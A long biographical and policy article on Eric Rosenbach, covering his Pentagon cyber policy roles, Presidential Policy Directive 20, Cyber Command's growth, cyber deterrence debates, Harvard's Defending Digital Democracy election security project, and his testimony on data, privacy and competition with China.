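# Eric Rosenbach and Harvard's Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program

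## From Pentagon cyber policy to Harvard, 2011 to 2017

Eric Rosenbach is an American national security official and lecturer who ran cyber policy at the US Defense Department, served as chief of staff to Defense Secretary Ash Carter, and then led Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs alongside Carter. The center is part of the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy, and studies international security, diplomacy, the environment, and science and technology policy. Rosenbach now directs its Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program (DETS), which covers military AI. His government experience is relevant to that work because the Pentagon was then deciding who could authorize the use of cyber weapons and how to acquire the technology for them from private companies. AI has since raised the same questions.

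A cyber operation breaks into, spies on, disrupts or damages computer systems. An information operation is an organized effort to change what people believe or do by spreading, leaking or amplifying content. One attack can combine the two. Rosenbach (2015) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement for the Record* that in late 2014 North Korean actors destroyed many of Sony Pictures' computers, put personal and company files on the internet, and threatened violence over a film the regime disliked. Destroying the computers was a cyber operation, while the leaks and threats were closer to an information operation.

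Attribution means establishing, and often publicly stating, who carried out such an operation. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making attackers expect to lose more than they would gain. Threats of punishment depend on attribution, since nobody can punish an attacker they cannot identify, but good defenses can deter even unidentified attackers.

### The offices

Rosenbach managed research at the Belfer Center from 2007 to 2010 and was working at a cybersecurity consultancy when the Pentagon hired him as Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy. The Cyber Security Summit's *Eric Rosenbach* dates the appointment to September 26, 2011. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced it on October 4, according to the Belfer Center's *Rosenbach Tapped for Pentagon Cyber Policy Role*. The deputy assistant secretary drafts and oversees the department's cyber policy and strategy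 but commands no forces.

Rosenbach's next post, Assistant Secretary for homeland defense and global security, required Senate confirmation. He appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee on February 25, 2014, and took office that September. The office had traditionally handled the defense of US territory and military help to civilian agencies after disasters. A reorganization under Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel added cyber, space and countering weapons of mass destruction. In his written answers in the committee's *Advance Questions for Eric Rosenbach*, he said he expected the enlarged office to provide senior civilian oversight of Cyber Command, the military command that conducts and defends against cyber operations. However, he named preventing a major terrorist attack as his first priority and the removal of Syria's chemical weapons as one of the most pressing tasks.

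Congress had meanwhile ordered the Pentagon to name a Principal Cyber Advisor, a single Senate-confirmed official to supervise cyber policy, operations, money, personnel and purchasing across the department. Hagel had not picked anyone when Rosenbach wrote those answers. By April 2015 Rosenbach was testifying under that title, which he held while also serving as assistant secretary. Congress later separated cyber policy from the assistant secretary's many other duties. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Katherine Sutton* traces the separate post of assistant secretary for cyber policy to the defense act for 2023.

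Rosenbach became Carter's chief of staff on July 6, 2015, according to *Eric Rosenbach*, his official biography from the Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses). Some accounts list him as assistant secretary until September 2015, but the official date is more reliable. He remained chief of staff until the administration ended in January 2017. A chief of staff has little formal authority but gains influence by managing which decisions reach the secretary and checking that the department carries them out.

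### Directive 20

American law treats military operations and intelligence gathering separately, but computer intrusions are hard to classify because the first steps look much the same whether the intruder means to spy on a foreign network or damage it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Operations in DOD Policy and Plans* (2014) describes a tension between Title 10 of the US Code, under which Cyber Command may attack networks, and Title 50, which governs the intelligence work of the National Security Agency (NSA).

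President Barack Obama's answer was Presidential Policy Directive 20, a classified order that he signed in mid-October 2012 and that leaked the following June. The text, the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-20*, divides activity by purpose:

- Network defense takes place on one's own systems, or with the owner's consent.
- Cyber collection means entering a system without permission to gather intelligence, with the intent to stay hidden.
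- Defensive cyber effects operations manipulate, disrupt or destroy something outside US government networks in order to stop an imminent threat or an attack under way.
- Offensive cyber effects operations are whatever else produces such effects.

The directive also requires the president's specific approval for any operation, including spying, that is reasonably likely to cause loss of life, serious retaliation against the United States, significant property damage, or serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. Operations meant to have effects inside the United States also need the president's approval. For effects abroad, the government must seek the consent of the country concerned, except in self-defense, in military action the president has approved, or in cases the president exempts.

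The one exception is an "Emergency Cyber Action," which the Defense Secretary may order without the president's prior approval if there is no time to get it and the aim is to prevent imminent loss of life or damage of lasting national importance. The action must be nonlethal, limited to what the threat requires and unlikely to have significant consequences, and the president must be told as soon as feasible.

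The first press accounts described the order as a loosening of the rules. FCW's *New rules for cyber warfare put the military on the offense* (2012) repeated a *Washington Post* story based on unnamed sources. The leaked text partly supports this reading, because it instructs the government to identify foreign targets of national importance and keep offensive tools available. But it reserves the decision to use those tools for very senior officials. Rosenbach stressed this limit in an interview with Pellerin (2013), in *DOD Readies Elements Crucial to Cyber Operations*, saying that offensive operations would be extremely rare. An account that mentions only the preparation or only the limits on use is therefore misleading.

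Some biographical accounts say Rosenbach co-wrote the directive, citing that same interview. In the interview, he called the directive the product of "a very intense yearlong effort" and described the Pentagon's own rules of engagement for cyberspace as closely intertwined with it, but he did not claim to have drafted anything. General Keith Alexander, then head of Cyber Command, told senators that the departments had negotiated the policy and the president had endorsed it. Rosenbach held the Pentagon's cyber policy post throughout that year, so he very probably took part in the negotiation, but there is no public evidence that he co-wrote the directive.

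### Building the force

In 2013 the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines began supplying Cyber Command with three kinds of teams. National mission teams were meant to stop a very significant attack on the country, combat mission teams to support commanders in the field, and cyber protection teams to guard the Pentagon's own networks. The plan called for 133 teams and nearly 6,200 people.

Cyber Command had developed alongside the NSA, sharing its director and much of its technology. Rosenbach supported keeping one leader for both, at least for the time being, but he wanted the command to have its own infrastructure. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that spies need to work without fear that a military operation will expose them. The military's platforms could be cheap, simple and disposable, since they did not have to remain usable after discovery.

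The schedule slipped, or at least the definition of completion changed. In February 2014 Rosenbach expected the force to mature fully no earlier than fiscal 2016. In April 2015 he expected teams to be "fully manned, trained, and equipped" in fiscal 2018, and 2016 was now the target only for initial capability. He blamed part of the delay on sequestration, the automatic budget cuts that had closed training schools.

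Equipment was a bigger worry than headcount. At the April 2015 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015), Senator Bill Nelson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the new forces "hollow" to a significant degree. Rosenbach agreed that Cyber Command lacked a robust network from which to run military campaigns and a command system for large, fast-moving operations. Fourteen months earlier he had written that the first teams had sufficient technical capabilities for their missions. The later statement is much less reassuring, though the two are compatible, since a few early teams can be well equipped while the command as a whole is not.

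Senator Deb Fischer, the Republican chair, also raised the question of funding. She calculated that only 8 percent of a $5.5 billion cyber budget, or about $440 million, would go to Cyber Command and its teams. Rosenbach questioned the figure, noting that the NSA and other agencies also spent money in support of the command, but then conceded that 8 percent was not enough. Lieutenant General Kevin McLaughlin, the command's deputy commander, said that his staff had done little analysis of whether 133 was the right number of teams and would need to see the whole force working first. A year later the head of the command, Rogers (2016), described a shift from building the organization to operating it in *Statement of Admiral Michael S Rogers*.

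### Deterrence and the 2015 strategy

Rosenbach used the same hearing to preview a new Defense Department cyber strategy, which Carter released at Stanford University the following week. It gave the department three missions: to defend its own networks, to defend the country against cyberattacks "of significant consequence", and to provide cyber options for military operations. The second mission was deliberately narrow. Rosenbach described it as covering the most serious 2 percent of attacks, then told another senator that the figure was only illustrative. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had the lead on most domestic cases. Rosenbach had already warned against overstating the military's role in domestic cybersecurity, as Lyle (2013) reported in *Pentagon Official Examines Law in Cyberspace Operations*.

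He described deterrence to the senators as pure cost-benefit analysis, and a line of algebra makes the logic easier to see. Suppose an attack has probability *p* of working and would bring the attacker a benefit *B*. Suppose also that the attacker faces probability *q* of being identified and punished, at cost *C*. A rational attacker holds back when

*pB* < *qC*.

Each part of the policy changes one of these terms. Stronger defenses lower *p*. Resilience, the ability to recover quickly, lowers *B*, because an attacker gains less from breaking something that is running again the next day. Attribution raises *q*, and the president's options for retaliation raise *C*. All four terms are the attacker's estimates, which is why Rosenbach called deterrence "largely a function of perception".

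Rosenbach preferred to keep economic sanctions and shows of military force available as responses to cyberattacks because, he said, the United States is "a glasshouse when it comes to cyber". Its heavy dependence on networks gives it more to lose from an exchange of cyberattacks, and he thought going on the offense would almost inevitably bring more attacks in return.

He also acknowledged that the approach was weaker against some adversaries. Russia and China were much easier to deter than North Korea or Iran, he said, and criminals and thieves of intellectual property were the hardest. When Fischer asked whether adversaries saw attacks on government agencies as low risk and high reward, he replied that they probably did for stealing data, but that a destructive attack on a military network would look far riskier. The policy was therefore most convincing against the least common attacks.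 This was a limitation, although failing to deter sabotage of a country's power grid would be worse than failing to deter theft.

Senator Joni Ernst pointed out that Congress had ordered the president to deliver a deterrence policy within 270 days and that the deadline had passed. Rosenbach admitted the report was late and said it was almost finished. Nelson doubted that deterrence could work at all against "rogue" states. Fischer made the most fundamental criticism. She said the Pentagon had made progress on defense but lagged badly in its ability to impose costs, and that in many respects adversaries were now deterring the United States. She and Rosenbach disagreed more about escalation than about the threat. His restraint was sensible if American cyberattacks mostly provoke more attacks, but a mistake if adversaries read restraint as permission.

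Policy later moved toward Fischer's position. In 2018 the Trump administration replaced Directive 20 with an order that let the military launch operations with fewer White House approvals. Under that year's Pentagon strategy, Cyber Command was to "defend forward," which Army Times described as getting as close as possible to adversaries and seeing what they were planning. Under the accompanying doctrine, persistent engagement, cyber forces are meant to contest adversaries continuously instead of relying on threats of retaliation. The approach outlasted a change of party, with support from Lloyd Austin, Joe Biden's nominee for Defense Secretary.

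The new doctrine may not have solved the problem. At a confirmation hearing in May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton was still complaining that the country had spent four years in "a defensive crouch" (DefenseScoop, 2025). The absence of a catastrophic attack is weak evidence either way, since adversaries may not have wanted to launch one.

### Buying and building technology

During the Stanford visit, Carter also announced an office in Silicon Valley that became the Defense Innovation Unit. Many of the companies making the best commercial software and electronics did not sell to the Pentagon, whose purchasing process could take years and favored contractors who knew its rules. The unit's staff took a problem from a military customer, looked for a company whose product came close to solving it, and paid for a prototype. They used agreements exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, so a small firm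 could get a contract in months.

The department was also bad at building and running its own software, so in November 2015 Carter set up the Defense Digital Service. He staffed it with a small team of engineers, many from private technology companies, who served short tours in government. They worked directly on troubled projects instead of writing requirements for a contractor. In 2016 the team ran "Hack the Pentagon", which paid outside hackers to find and report security flaws in the department's public websites.

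The Harvard Kennedy School credits Rosenbach with "establishing and managing" the Innovation Unit and the Digital Service, and the Belfer Center credits him with "forging and managing" them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Eric Rosenbach*, a biography from his 2018 appearance there, adds the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. Short professional biographies like these tend to leave out other people's contributions, so they don't establish how much of the work was his. Carter announced the Innovation Unit before Rosenbach became chief of staff and launched the Digital Service after, so a founding role is more plausible for the Digital Service. Managing both would have been a normal part of the chief of staff's job.

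### Return to Harvard

Rosenbach returned to the Belfer Center in May 2017 as co-director, alongside Carter, who succeeded Graham Allison as director. The Center published their plans that winter, which were to keep its core work on international security and add more on technology. Carter wanted to take the approach the Center had used for nuclear weapons and climate change and apply it to "a fuller range of science and technology issues." He was worried about jobs as well as weapons, and said that thousands of engineers were working on driverless cars while few people were thinking about the drivers. Rosenbach's first big undertaking was the Defending Digital Democracy Project (D3P), a bipartisan effort to protect elections. The two men also wanted to train students for government, and they recruited former officials such as Susan Rice and Lisa Monaco as fellows.

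Carter died in October 2022. Rosenbach remained co-director until June 2023, and Meghan O'Sullivan, a Kennedy School professor and former deputy national security adviser, took over as director that summer. Rosenbach kept a seat on the Center's board and stayed on at the school as a senior lecturer.

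## Protecting elections from cyber and information attacks, 2017 to 2020

Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election combined cyber operations with information operations, two kinds of work that the Pentagon had kept separate in its own organization. Russian intelligence officers stole and leaked campaign files, while paid operatives spread divisive material on social media. Senator Mark Warner said in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2018) that hackers had also reached 90,000 voter registration records in Illinois and targeted at least 20 other states. Federal officials found no evidence that anyone had changed a vote.

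The Belfer Center launched the Defending Digital Democracy Project (D3P) on July 18, 2017, according to Axios' *Robby Mook, Matt Rhoades work to protect voting from cyberattack* (2017). To lead it with him, Rosenbach recruited a Democrat and a Republican who had each managed a presidential campaign: Robby Mook had run Hillary Clinton's in 2016, and Matt Rhoades had run Mitt Romney's in 2012. Hackers had attacked presidential campaigns in both years. "Cyber deterrence starts with strong cyber defense," Rosenbach said in the Belfer Center's *Defending Digital Democracy Project Aims to Protect Election Integrity*.

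Facebook supplied the project's seed money, as Wu reported in *Facebook Sponsors Kennedy School Project to Protect Elections from Hackers*, and its security chief, Alex Stamos, joined the team alongside a senior Google security official. This was a conflict of interest because Russian operatives had used Facebook to reach voters. The conflict does not seem to have softened Rosenbach's public statements, since he later told Congress that Facebook's disregard for privacy was a significant national security vulnerability.

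### The playbooks

In *Defending Digital Democracy*, his prepared statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee in March 2018, Rosenbach called campaigns the "soft underbelly" of American elections. They are chaotic and short of money, and security is rarely a priority. The Russians had broken into the Democratic campaign by spear phishing, which takes persistence more than technical skill. The attacker sends a message tailored to trick a particular person into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

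D3P's campaign playbook therefore concentrated on cheap precautions. In its checklist, the Belfer Center told managers to train staff to spot suspicious messages, keep files with a large commercial cloud service, and require two-factor authentication. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. According to SC Magazine's *Defending Digital Democracy Project issues guidebook for securing election campaigns*, campaigns should also use encrypted messaging, keep business off personal email accounts, and set emails to delete themselves after a fixed time. Automatic deletion does not prevent a break-in, but it reduces the number of emails an intruder can leak.

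The playbook for state and local election officials came out on February 13, 2018. Michael Sulmeyer, who ran the Belfer Center's Cyber Security Project, presented the playbook's ten recommendations that afternoon at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *The Department of Defense's Role in Protecting Democratic Elections* (2021). Several were ordinary security advice: strong passwords, limits on who can use a system, backups, and the isolation of sensitive data. The most important of those specific to elections were to keep a paper record of every vote and to audit the results.

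If someone tampers with a voting machine that keeps only electronic records, a recount just repeats the same totals. With paper ballots, officials can count a sample by hand and compare it with the machine totals. A risk-limiting audit uses statistics to decide how large the sample must be, and closer races require more ballots. The audit gives officials a way to detect a wrong result and to show doubters when a result is correct, though it cannot prevent a hack.

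D3P also published two guides on communicating with the public during an incident. Rosenbach thought officials' instinct to avoid the press was understandable but dangerous, because silence leaves false claims unanswered.

### Inside the election offices

By March 2018 the team had done field research at 34 state and local election offices, watched the November 2017 elections in three states, and surveyed 37 states and territories. Of those surveyed, 97 percent, or presumably 36 of the 37, used a private vendor in some capacity, which might mean anything from supplying voting machines to supplying a public website. Some vendors served several states, so one break-in could affect many places at once. Election officials' most frequent concern was a lack of money for security, especially in small counties.

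The project also ran crisis simulations, in which officials worked through invented emergencies and practiced deciding what to do and what to tell the public. The March 2018 event brought together more than 160 officials from 38 states and gave them materials to repeat the exercise in their own states. In *Securing America's Digital Democracy*, his prepared statement to a House appropriations subcommittee, Rosenbach (2019) reported that three simulations had included over 350 officials from more than 40 states. By then, fifteen states had held their own, and ten had spent federal election grants on simulations based on D3P's work.

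The project reported those numbers itself, and they measure activity, not whether officials who took part handled real incidents better. The most persuasive evidence is the ten states' decision to spend grant money this way, because they could have spent it on something else.

### The glass house

In his 2018 statement to the Senate, Rosenbach again compared the United States to a "glass house," exposed by its dependence on networks, and extended the comparison to information operations. America's openness lets foreign governments reach its voters, while authoritarian states can censor what comes in. Social networks also let a small team of operatives reach huge audiences with messages tailored to each group.

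He wanted four groups to act. State governments would adopt better security practices and lead the response to incidents, and campaigns would fix their basic weaknesses. Social media companies would change algorithms that rewarded whatever attracted the most clicks. The federal government would support the states and campaigns, oversee the companies and confront the attackers. Their shared goals were:

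- stronger defenses and faster recovery;
- a national plan for responding to incidents, rehearsed in advance;
- precise and legal offensive cyber capabilities to disrupt attacks at their source;
- a clear public policy of deterrence.

Rosenbach used the glass house metaphor in 2015 to argue for restraint, and in 2018 to argue that a weak response was leaving the country exposed. Both conclusions can follow from the same vulnerability, but they call for different responses, and he did not explain to the senators how the country could hit back without provoking the retaliation he had once expected.

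### A few counties

Counties, and in some states towns, run American elections, using different equipment and procedures. Many officials consider this a protection. Amy Cohen, who directed the National Association of State Election Directors, said at the same hearing that the variety of equipment and the number of precincts made a large-scale attack on voting equipment harder. She added that voting machines are not connected to the internet and that election-night totals are unofficial until officials check them.

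Rosenbach called security through complexity "a myth." He argued that thousands of separate systems are hard to patch and monitor, and that an attacker who wants to destroy trust needs to target only a handful of counties.

Some invented numbers show why both of them could be right. Suppose there are 3,000 election offices, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of suffering a visible security incident. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident somewhere is

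1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

Changing the outcome of a national race is far harder, because the attacker would have to alter enough votes in the right places and get past the paper records. Decentralization protects the result, as Cohen said, but it also makes an embarrassing failure more likely.

Suppose hackers break into three counties' public results websites and swap the candidates' vote totals, so the losing candidate appears to be ahead. Officials notice within an hour and take the sites down. The ballots are untouched, and the final count confirms the real winner. But screenshots are already circulating, and the loser's supporters have a reason to ask what else the hackers changed, even in counties that weren't hacked. Rosenbach told senators that Russia had done something similar in Ukraine, hacking the web page that announced the results and leaving the country in confusion for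 days.

The damage in such a case depends heavily on what officials do next. If they can quickly produce paper ballots and an audit, they can answer doubts about the result. Rosenbach wanted them to disclose any real compromise publicly, because the news would probably leak anyway and make their silence look like a cover-up. Cohen and Jim Condos, Vermont's secretary of state, were more cautious because they worried about frightening voters. Condos also warned that publicity could discourage states from reporting incidents to their partners. Rosenbach had the better argument about actual break-ins, but the case for disclosing failed probes is less clear, because announcing every one could create the distrust an attacker wants.

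Decentralization may also protect elections less than the number of counties suggests, because counties that buy from the same company share risks. Warner recalled Belfer research showing that more than 60 percent of American voters had used systems from a single vendor, though he thought the figure dated from about 2012.

### What the House testimony added

By February 2019, US intelligence agencies had found no evidence that foreign governments had materially affected election or campaign systems in the 2018 midterms. Rosenbach credited better-prepared state and local officials but warned the House subcommittee that adversaries were already planning for 2020.

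Congress had given the states $380 million for election security the year before. Rosenbach asked for regular funding instead of one-off grants because equipment needs maintenance every year, and he wanted the funding tied to progress in adopting a federal cybersecurity framework. He also called for a national privacy law, partly to keep Americans' data from Russian and Chinese intelligence services.

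He was more specific about offense than he had been a year earlier. He said the United States could not keep "absorbing the blows" and praised Cyber Command for operations intended to stop Russian operatives from interfering. He now described public attribution as the most important way to impose greater consequences on attackers, and he wanted sanctions and targeted cyber operations to accompany it. He also warned that deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, would probably play a large part in the next election.

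### Deterrence or persistence

Richard Harknett, a University of Cincinnati political scientist who had been a scholar in residence at Cyber Command and the NSA, made the strongest case against deterrence at the Armed Services hearing. He argued that the nuclear model, in which success means that nothing happens, does not fit cyberspace, where activity is constant. New software and vulnerabilities appear daily, so attackers' estimates of what they could gain or lose change too quickly for a threat to keep deterring them. Because the United States deters open war so well, its rivals also have strong reason to act below that threshold, where they can weaken a country without provoking a military response.

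Harknett concluded that American forces had to use their capabilities instead of holding them in reserve. Defenders who wait at their own networks start work only after the first breach. He wanted American forces to defend forward and disable an adversary's tools before an attack. He compared it to wrestling, in which opponents are in constant contact and each tries to stay one move ahead. Adversaries might eventually give up, but only because their attacks kept failing.

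For elections, this meant targeting the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg organization that ran fake social media accounts. Harknett wanted Cyber Command to be able to disrupt the agency's automated accounts while they were pushing a divisive topic. Sulmeyer, Rosenbach's colleague, supported deterrence but did not want election security to depend on it. He proposed options ranging from cutting operatives off from hijacked computers to deleting accounts or erasing systems.

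In the deterrence inequality, *pB* < *qC*, threats of punishment raise *qC*. Persistent engagement mainly lowers *p*, the attacker's chance of success, by breaking the attacker's tools.

Rosenbach agreed with Harknett about much of what Cyber Command should do. Both wanted it to act abroad before attacks reached American voters, and Rosenbach also wanted it to take over the military's information operations from Special Operations Command. But they disagreed about why this would work. Rosenbach said the operations would increase the consequences of interference for adversaries, which makes the operations part of deterrence. When Senator Angus King asked whether the country needed a cyber deterrence strategy so that adversaries would expect consequences, Rosenbach said he "could not agree more strongly." He also relied on indictments and sanctions, which punish attackers after an attack.

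Disruption and better defense explain the outcome of the 2018 midterms at least as well as deterrence does. Cyber Command acted against Russian operatives before the vote, states improved their defenses, and Moscow may have cared less about a midterm than a presidential race. If deterrence had worked, adversaries should have lost interest, but Rosenbach himself said they were preparing for 2020.

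The harder problem is whether constant disruption leads to escalation. Harknett described cyberspace as fluid, with the initiative always in play, and rejected the idea that it is unstable and that operations there escalate. If he was right, constant disruption carries little risk, whereas Rosenbach's 2015 warning implies that it invites more attacks. Rosenbach's call for "precise" and "targeted" operations suggests he had limited ones in mind, but he never specified the limit.

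Heather Conley of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubted that the Pentagon should lead. She said that Russian operatives amplify existing divisions and that their material would look increasingly American. Disabling servers would do little for voters who could not recognize manipulation, so she put more weight on public education. She also suggested threatening to cut Russia off from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments.

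### What became of the proposals

In 2018 Rosenbach said D3P was developing a Democracy Defense Service, a group of experts who would help states on request, modeled on the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service. He did not mention the planned service when he described D3P's work to the House eleven months later, and it apparently never launched.

The Belfer Center's *Proposal for Bipartisan Political Information Sharing And Analysis Organization* (2017) suggested a body through which both parties could share warnings about hackers. Campaign finance law was an obstacle to helping campaigns, because it bars corporations from giving to federal candidates and can treat free services as gifts. In September 2018 a nonprofit called Defending Digital Campaigns asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for permission to offer campaigns free or cheap security help. According to Ratliff's *FEC approves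 proposal offering cybersecurity services to campaigns*, former managers of Democratic and Republican presidential campaigns led the group.

The FEC agreed in May 2019, reasoning in *AO 2018-12* (2019) that enforcing the ban on foreign contributions requires countermeasures inside the United States. National party committees and presidential candidates polling above 5 percent qualify for help. Congressional candidates qualify if they have reached the general election ballot or raised at least $50,000 (House) or $100,000 (Senate). The nonprofit must treat the parties alike, refuse foreign donations and disclose its donors.

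Campaign finance reformers had objected to the reasoning. The Campaign Legal Center's *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-12, Draft A* (2018) supported protecting candidates but accused the commission of "dangerously bending the law" in an early draft. The final ruling may cease to apply if intelligence or national security officials judge that the foreign threat has materially declined. In July 2019 the commission separately allowed a security company to give campaigns discounts that it also offered to others, The Washington Times (2019) reported. Defending Digital Campaigns was still advising campaigns in 2026, when its leaders spoke to NationBuilder, a campaign software company.

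The federal government now gives states less help with election security. In 2019 Rosenbach applauded the creation of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helped states find weaknesses in their systems and share warnings. Since January 2025 the second Trump administration has cut thousands of workers whose jobs included election security, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security*. In *Testimony of Lawrence Norden* (2026), Norden told a Senate forum that the administration had also closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, and ended funding for nationwide networks that let states warn one another. Norden works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that strongly opposes the administration's election policies. In the Center's 2026 survey of election officials,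 75 percent said their state or local governments had not provided extra money to make up for the cuts.

CISA published an election security plan in September 2026, 40 days before the midterms, but officials told ABC News that it came too late (*40 days to midterms*, 2026). Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day, though DiMolfetta's *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (2026) reported that smaller jurisdictions had fewer resources. On the eve of the vote, Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quoted a *New York Times* report that the agency would be "largely absent." Clark and Mannix's *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (2026) reported that the administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency.

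The parts of Rosenbach's plan that depended least on the federal government have lasted best. Nearly every jurisdiction now keeps paper records of votes, Norden said, and dozens of states have set aside their own money to stay in the warning networks. D3P was one of many groups that pushed for paper records, so it deserves only part of the credit.

### Human reviewers and deepfakes

Rosenbach told the Senate in 2018 that social media companies needed people to flag suspicious content and accounts. He said automated systems were easily fooled and that, for the foreseeable future, nothing would substitute for human understanding of language in dealing with national security threats. This was reasonable when software struggled with slang, irony and context, but it is no longer true of the technology. Language models can now read a post in context, compare it with thousands of others and explain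 why a group of accounts looks coordinated. TikTok cut hundreds of moderation jobs in 2024 and 2025 as it moved more of the work to AI.

The case for human reviewers now rests on accountability, because someone has to decide what counts as foreign manipulation and answer for it when a platform silences a real citizen. Better detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it, and Norden said there was less monitoring of social media in 2026, after the federal closures and political attacks on independent researchers.

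The deepfake warning was right about the technology but too early. Harknett had gone further than Rosenbach, predicting in February 2018 that within 16 months a senator would be unable to disprove a fabricated video. But deepfakes played little part in the 2020 election. In January 2024, a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Norden now says that even unsophisticated actors can produce convincing election disinformation instantly.

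Rosenbach had told the Senate that an attacker could destroy trust in an election just by persuading people that it was rigged. He was right about that, but he expected the attacker to be a foreign government. The New Hampshire calls came from an American, and so did the most damaging false claims about the 2020 election, which required neither hacking nor AI. According to Norden, election officials in 2026 also had to answer false claims from the president and his administration.

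## Data, cyber risk and competition with China, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019 Rosenbach requested a national privacy law, among many other things, in House testimony on elections. On March 7 he made it his first recommendation for competing with China, testifying at the first hearing of a new Senate Commerce subcommittee on security. The other witnesses were Samm Sacks, who studied Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America; Daniel Rosen of the research firm Rhodium Group; and Josh Kallmer of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. The hearing transcript is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *China* (2023).

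Rosenbach argued in his *Prepared Statement* that information had become "the world's most consequential and contested geopolitical resource," in large part because of AI. Machine-learning programs improve by finding patterns in examples. He said developers now needed large amounts of good data more than a brilliant programmer, which gave governments a motive to collect, buy or steal records that had once interested only the companies holding them. He said China recognized this first and combined state investment, weak privacy rules, a central plan for AI and theft by its intelligence services, while the United States had no national strategy.

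The claim that China was first to recognize the value of data has some support. Pottinger and Feith, two former Trump administration officials, noted that Xi Jinping compared data to oil in 2013, four years before *The Economist* popularized the comparison. But Google and Facebook had already built enormous businesses on personal data by then, so China was early in making data a national priority rather than in recognizing its value.

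### Information power

Rosenbach said countries were competing over information power, which he defined for the senators as states' ability to "acquire, refine, protect, and use information to advance their interests." He and Katherine Mansted, an adviser at the Australian National University's National Security College, had used the term in a 2018 paper on information operations. Their paper *The Geopolitics of Information*, which the Belfer Center published in May 2019, described the same power by its uses: influencing other countries, creating wealth, making better decisions than rivals, and communicating quickly and securely. This description is more complete than the definition he gave the senators but harder to test, since it covers much of what a modern government does.

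In 1998 the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had sorted information into free information that people give away, commercial information, and strategic information such as state secrets. Rosenbach and Mansted argued that these categories were merging. Software that recognizes friends in photographs can help an army identify targets, and data from a fitness tracker can help a spy blackmail an official.

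Rosenbach and Mansted called one result "information mercantilism," in which governments protect their own data industries and try to keep foreigners away from the data. China, Russia and India had all passed data localization laws, which require companies to store certain data inside the country. The two said many governments saw this as a zero-sum race. Comparing data to oil encourages that view but is misleading, because data can be copied. When hackers copied the credit bureau Equifax's files in 2017, Equifax still had them, and the damage came from other people being able to read them.

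The two authors also warned about attacks that alter data instead of stealing it. They cited the early example of Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges while sending false readings to the monitoring system. A manufacturer whose quality-control software relied on corrupted data could ship faulty products for months before noticing.

Rosenbach and Mansted's proposal for deterrence is harder to defend. They wanted democracies to warn authoritarian governments that launching information attacks would put their own control over information at home at risk. The same paper argues that these governments see such control as a core national interest. That is why the threat would frighten them, but it also makes escalation more likely. Rosenbach and Mansted acknowledged this danger and said the thresholds needed more study.

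### The recommendations

Three of Rosenbach's proposals would have protected American data in different ways. A privacy law would limit what companies collect and require them to protect it. Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, would make stolen files less useful. Limits on foreign ownership would stop a Chinese investor from buying a company to get records that hackers could not steal. Rosenbach wanted Congress to clarify the law on encryption, but he did not say how it should settle the long dispute over police access to encrypted messages.

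The privacy law was also meant to help business. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that the magazine Majalla reprinted as *How to Win the Battle Over Data*, Rosenbach and Mansted wrote that an American company could face more than 50 overlapping and sometimes contradictory data laws. A single standard would help small companies most, because they are least able to afford lawyers.

The other proposals aimed to help American companies outgrow their Chinese rivals. Rosenbach wanted faster local permits for 5G mobile networks and more partnerships like the Defense Innovation Unit. He also wanted more H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners, and liked the Silicon Valley idea of giving a green card to every computer science graduate, including Chinese graduates.

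Rosenbach's position on competition law changed within three months. In March he warned that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could inadvertently weaken American companies against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. He named no case, but the FTC was then awaiting a ruling in its antitrust suit against Qualcomm, a leading American designer of 5G chips. The May paper left out that warning and suggested new antitrust legislation, on the grounds that a dominant company is a single point of failure. Facebook's business decisions, for instance, had been almost the only barrier between Russian operatives and American voters in 2016. The two positions are compatible, but Rosenbach never explained how regulators should distinguish a case like Qualcomm's from one like Facebook's.

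### Who stole the data, and why

Rosenbach cited four data thefts, from the hotel chain Marriott, the health insurer Anthem, Equifax, and the Office of Personnel Management, which held security clearance files. In his written statement, he said the Chinese were "almost certainly" responsible, but he told the senators without qualification that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, was behind all four.

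The written version has proved more accurate. In February 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute with the Equifax hack, according to Roll Call's *Four in Chinese military charged with hacking U.S. credit files* (2020). In the speech published as *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, Barr attributed the other three thefts to China but not to its military. In May 2019 prosecutors had charged a Chinese man over the Anthem hack without alleging that he worked for the government.

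The claim about AI is much weaker. Rosenbach told the Senate it was "highly likely" that the stolen data had helped Chinese AI development. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, he and Mansted said only that China "could" use the clearance files that way, and Barr said such thefts "can feed" AI tools. No public evidence shows that anyone trained a Chinese system on the stolen records.

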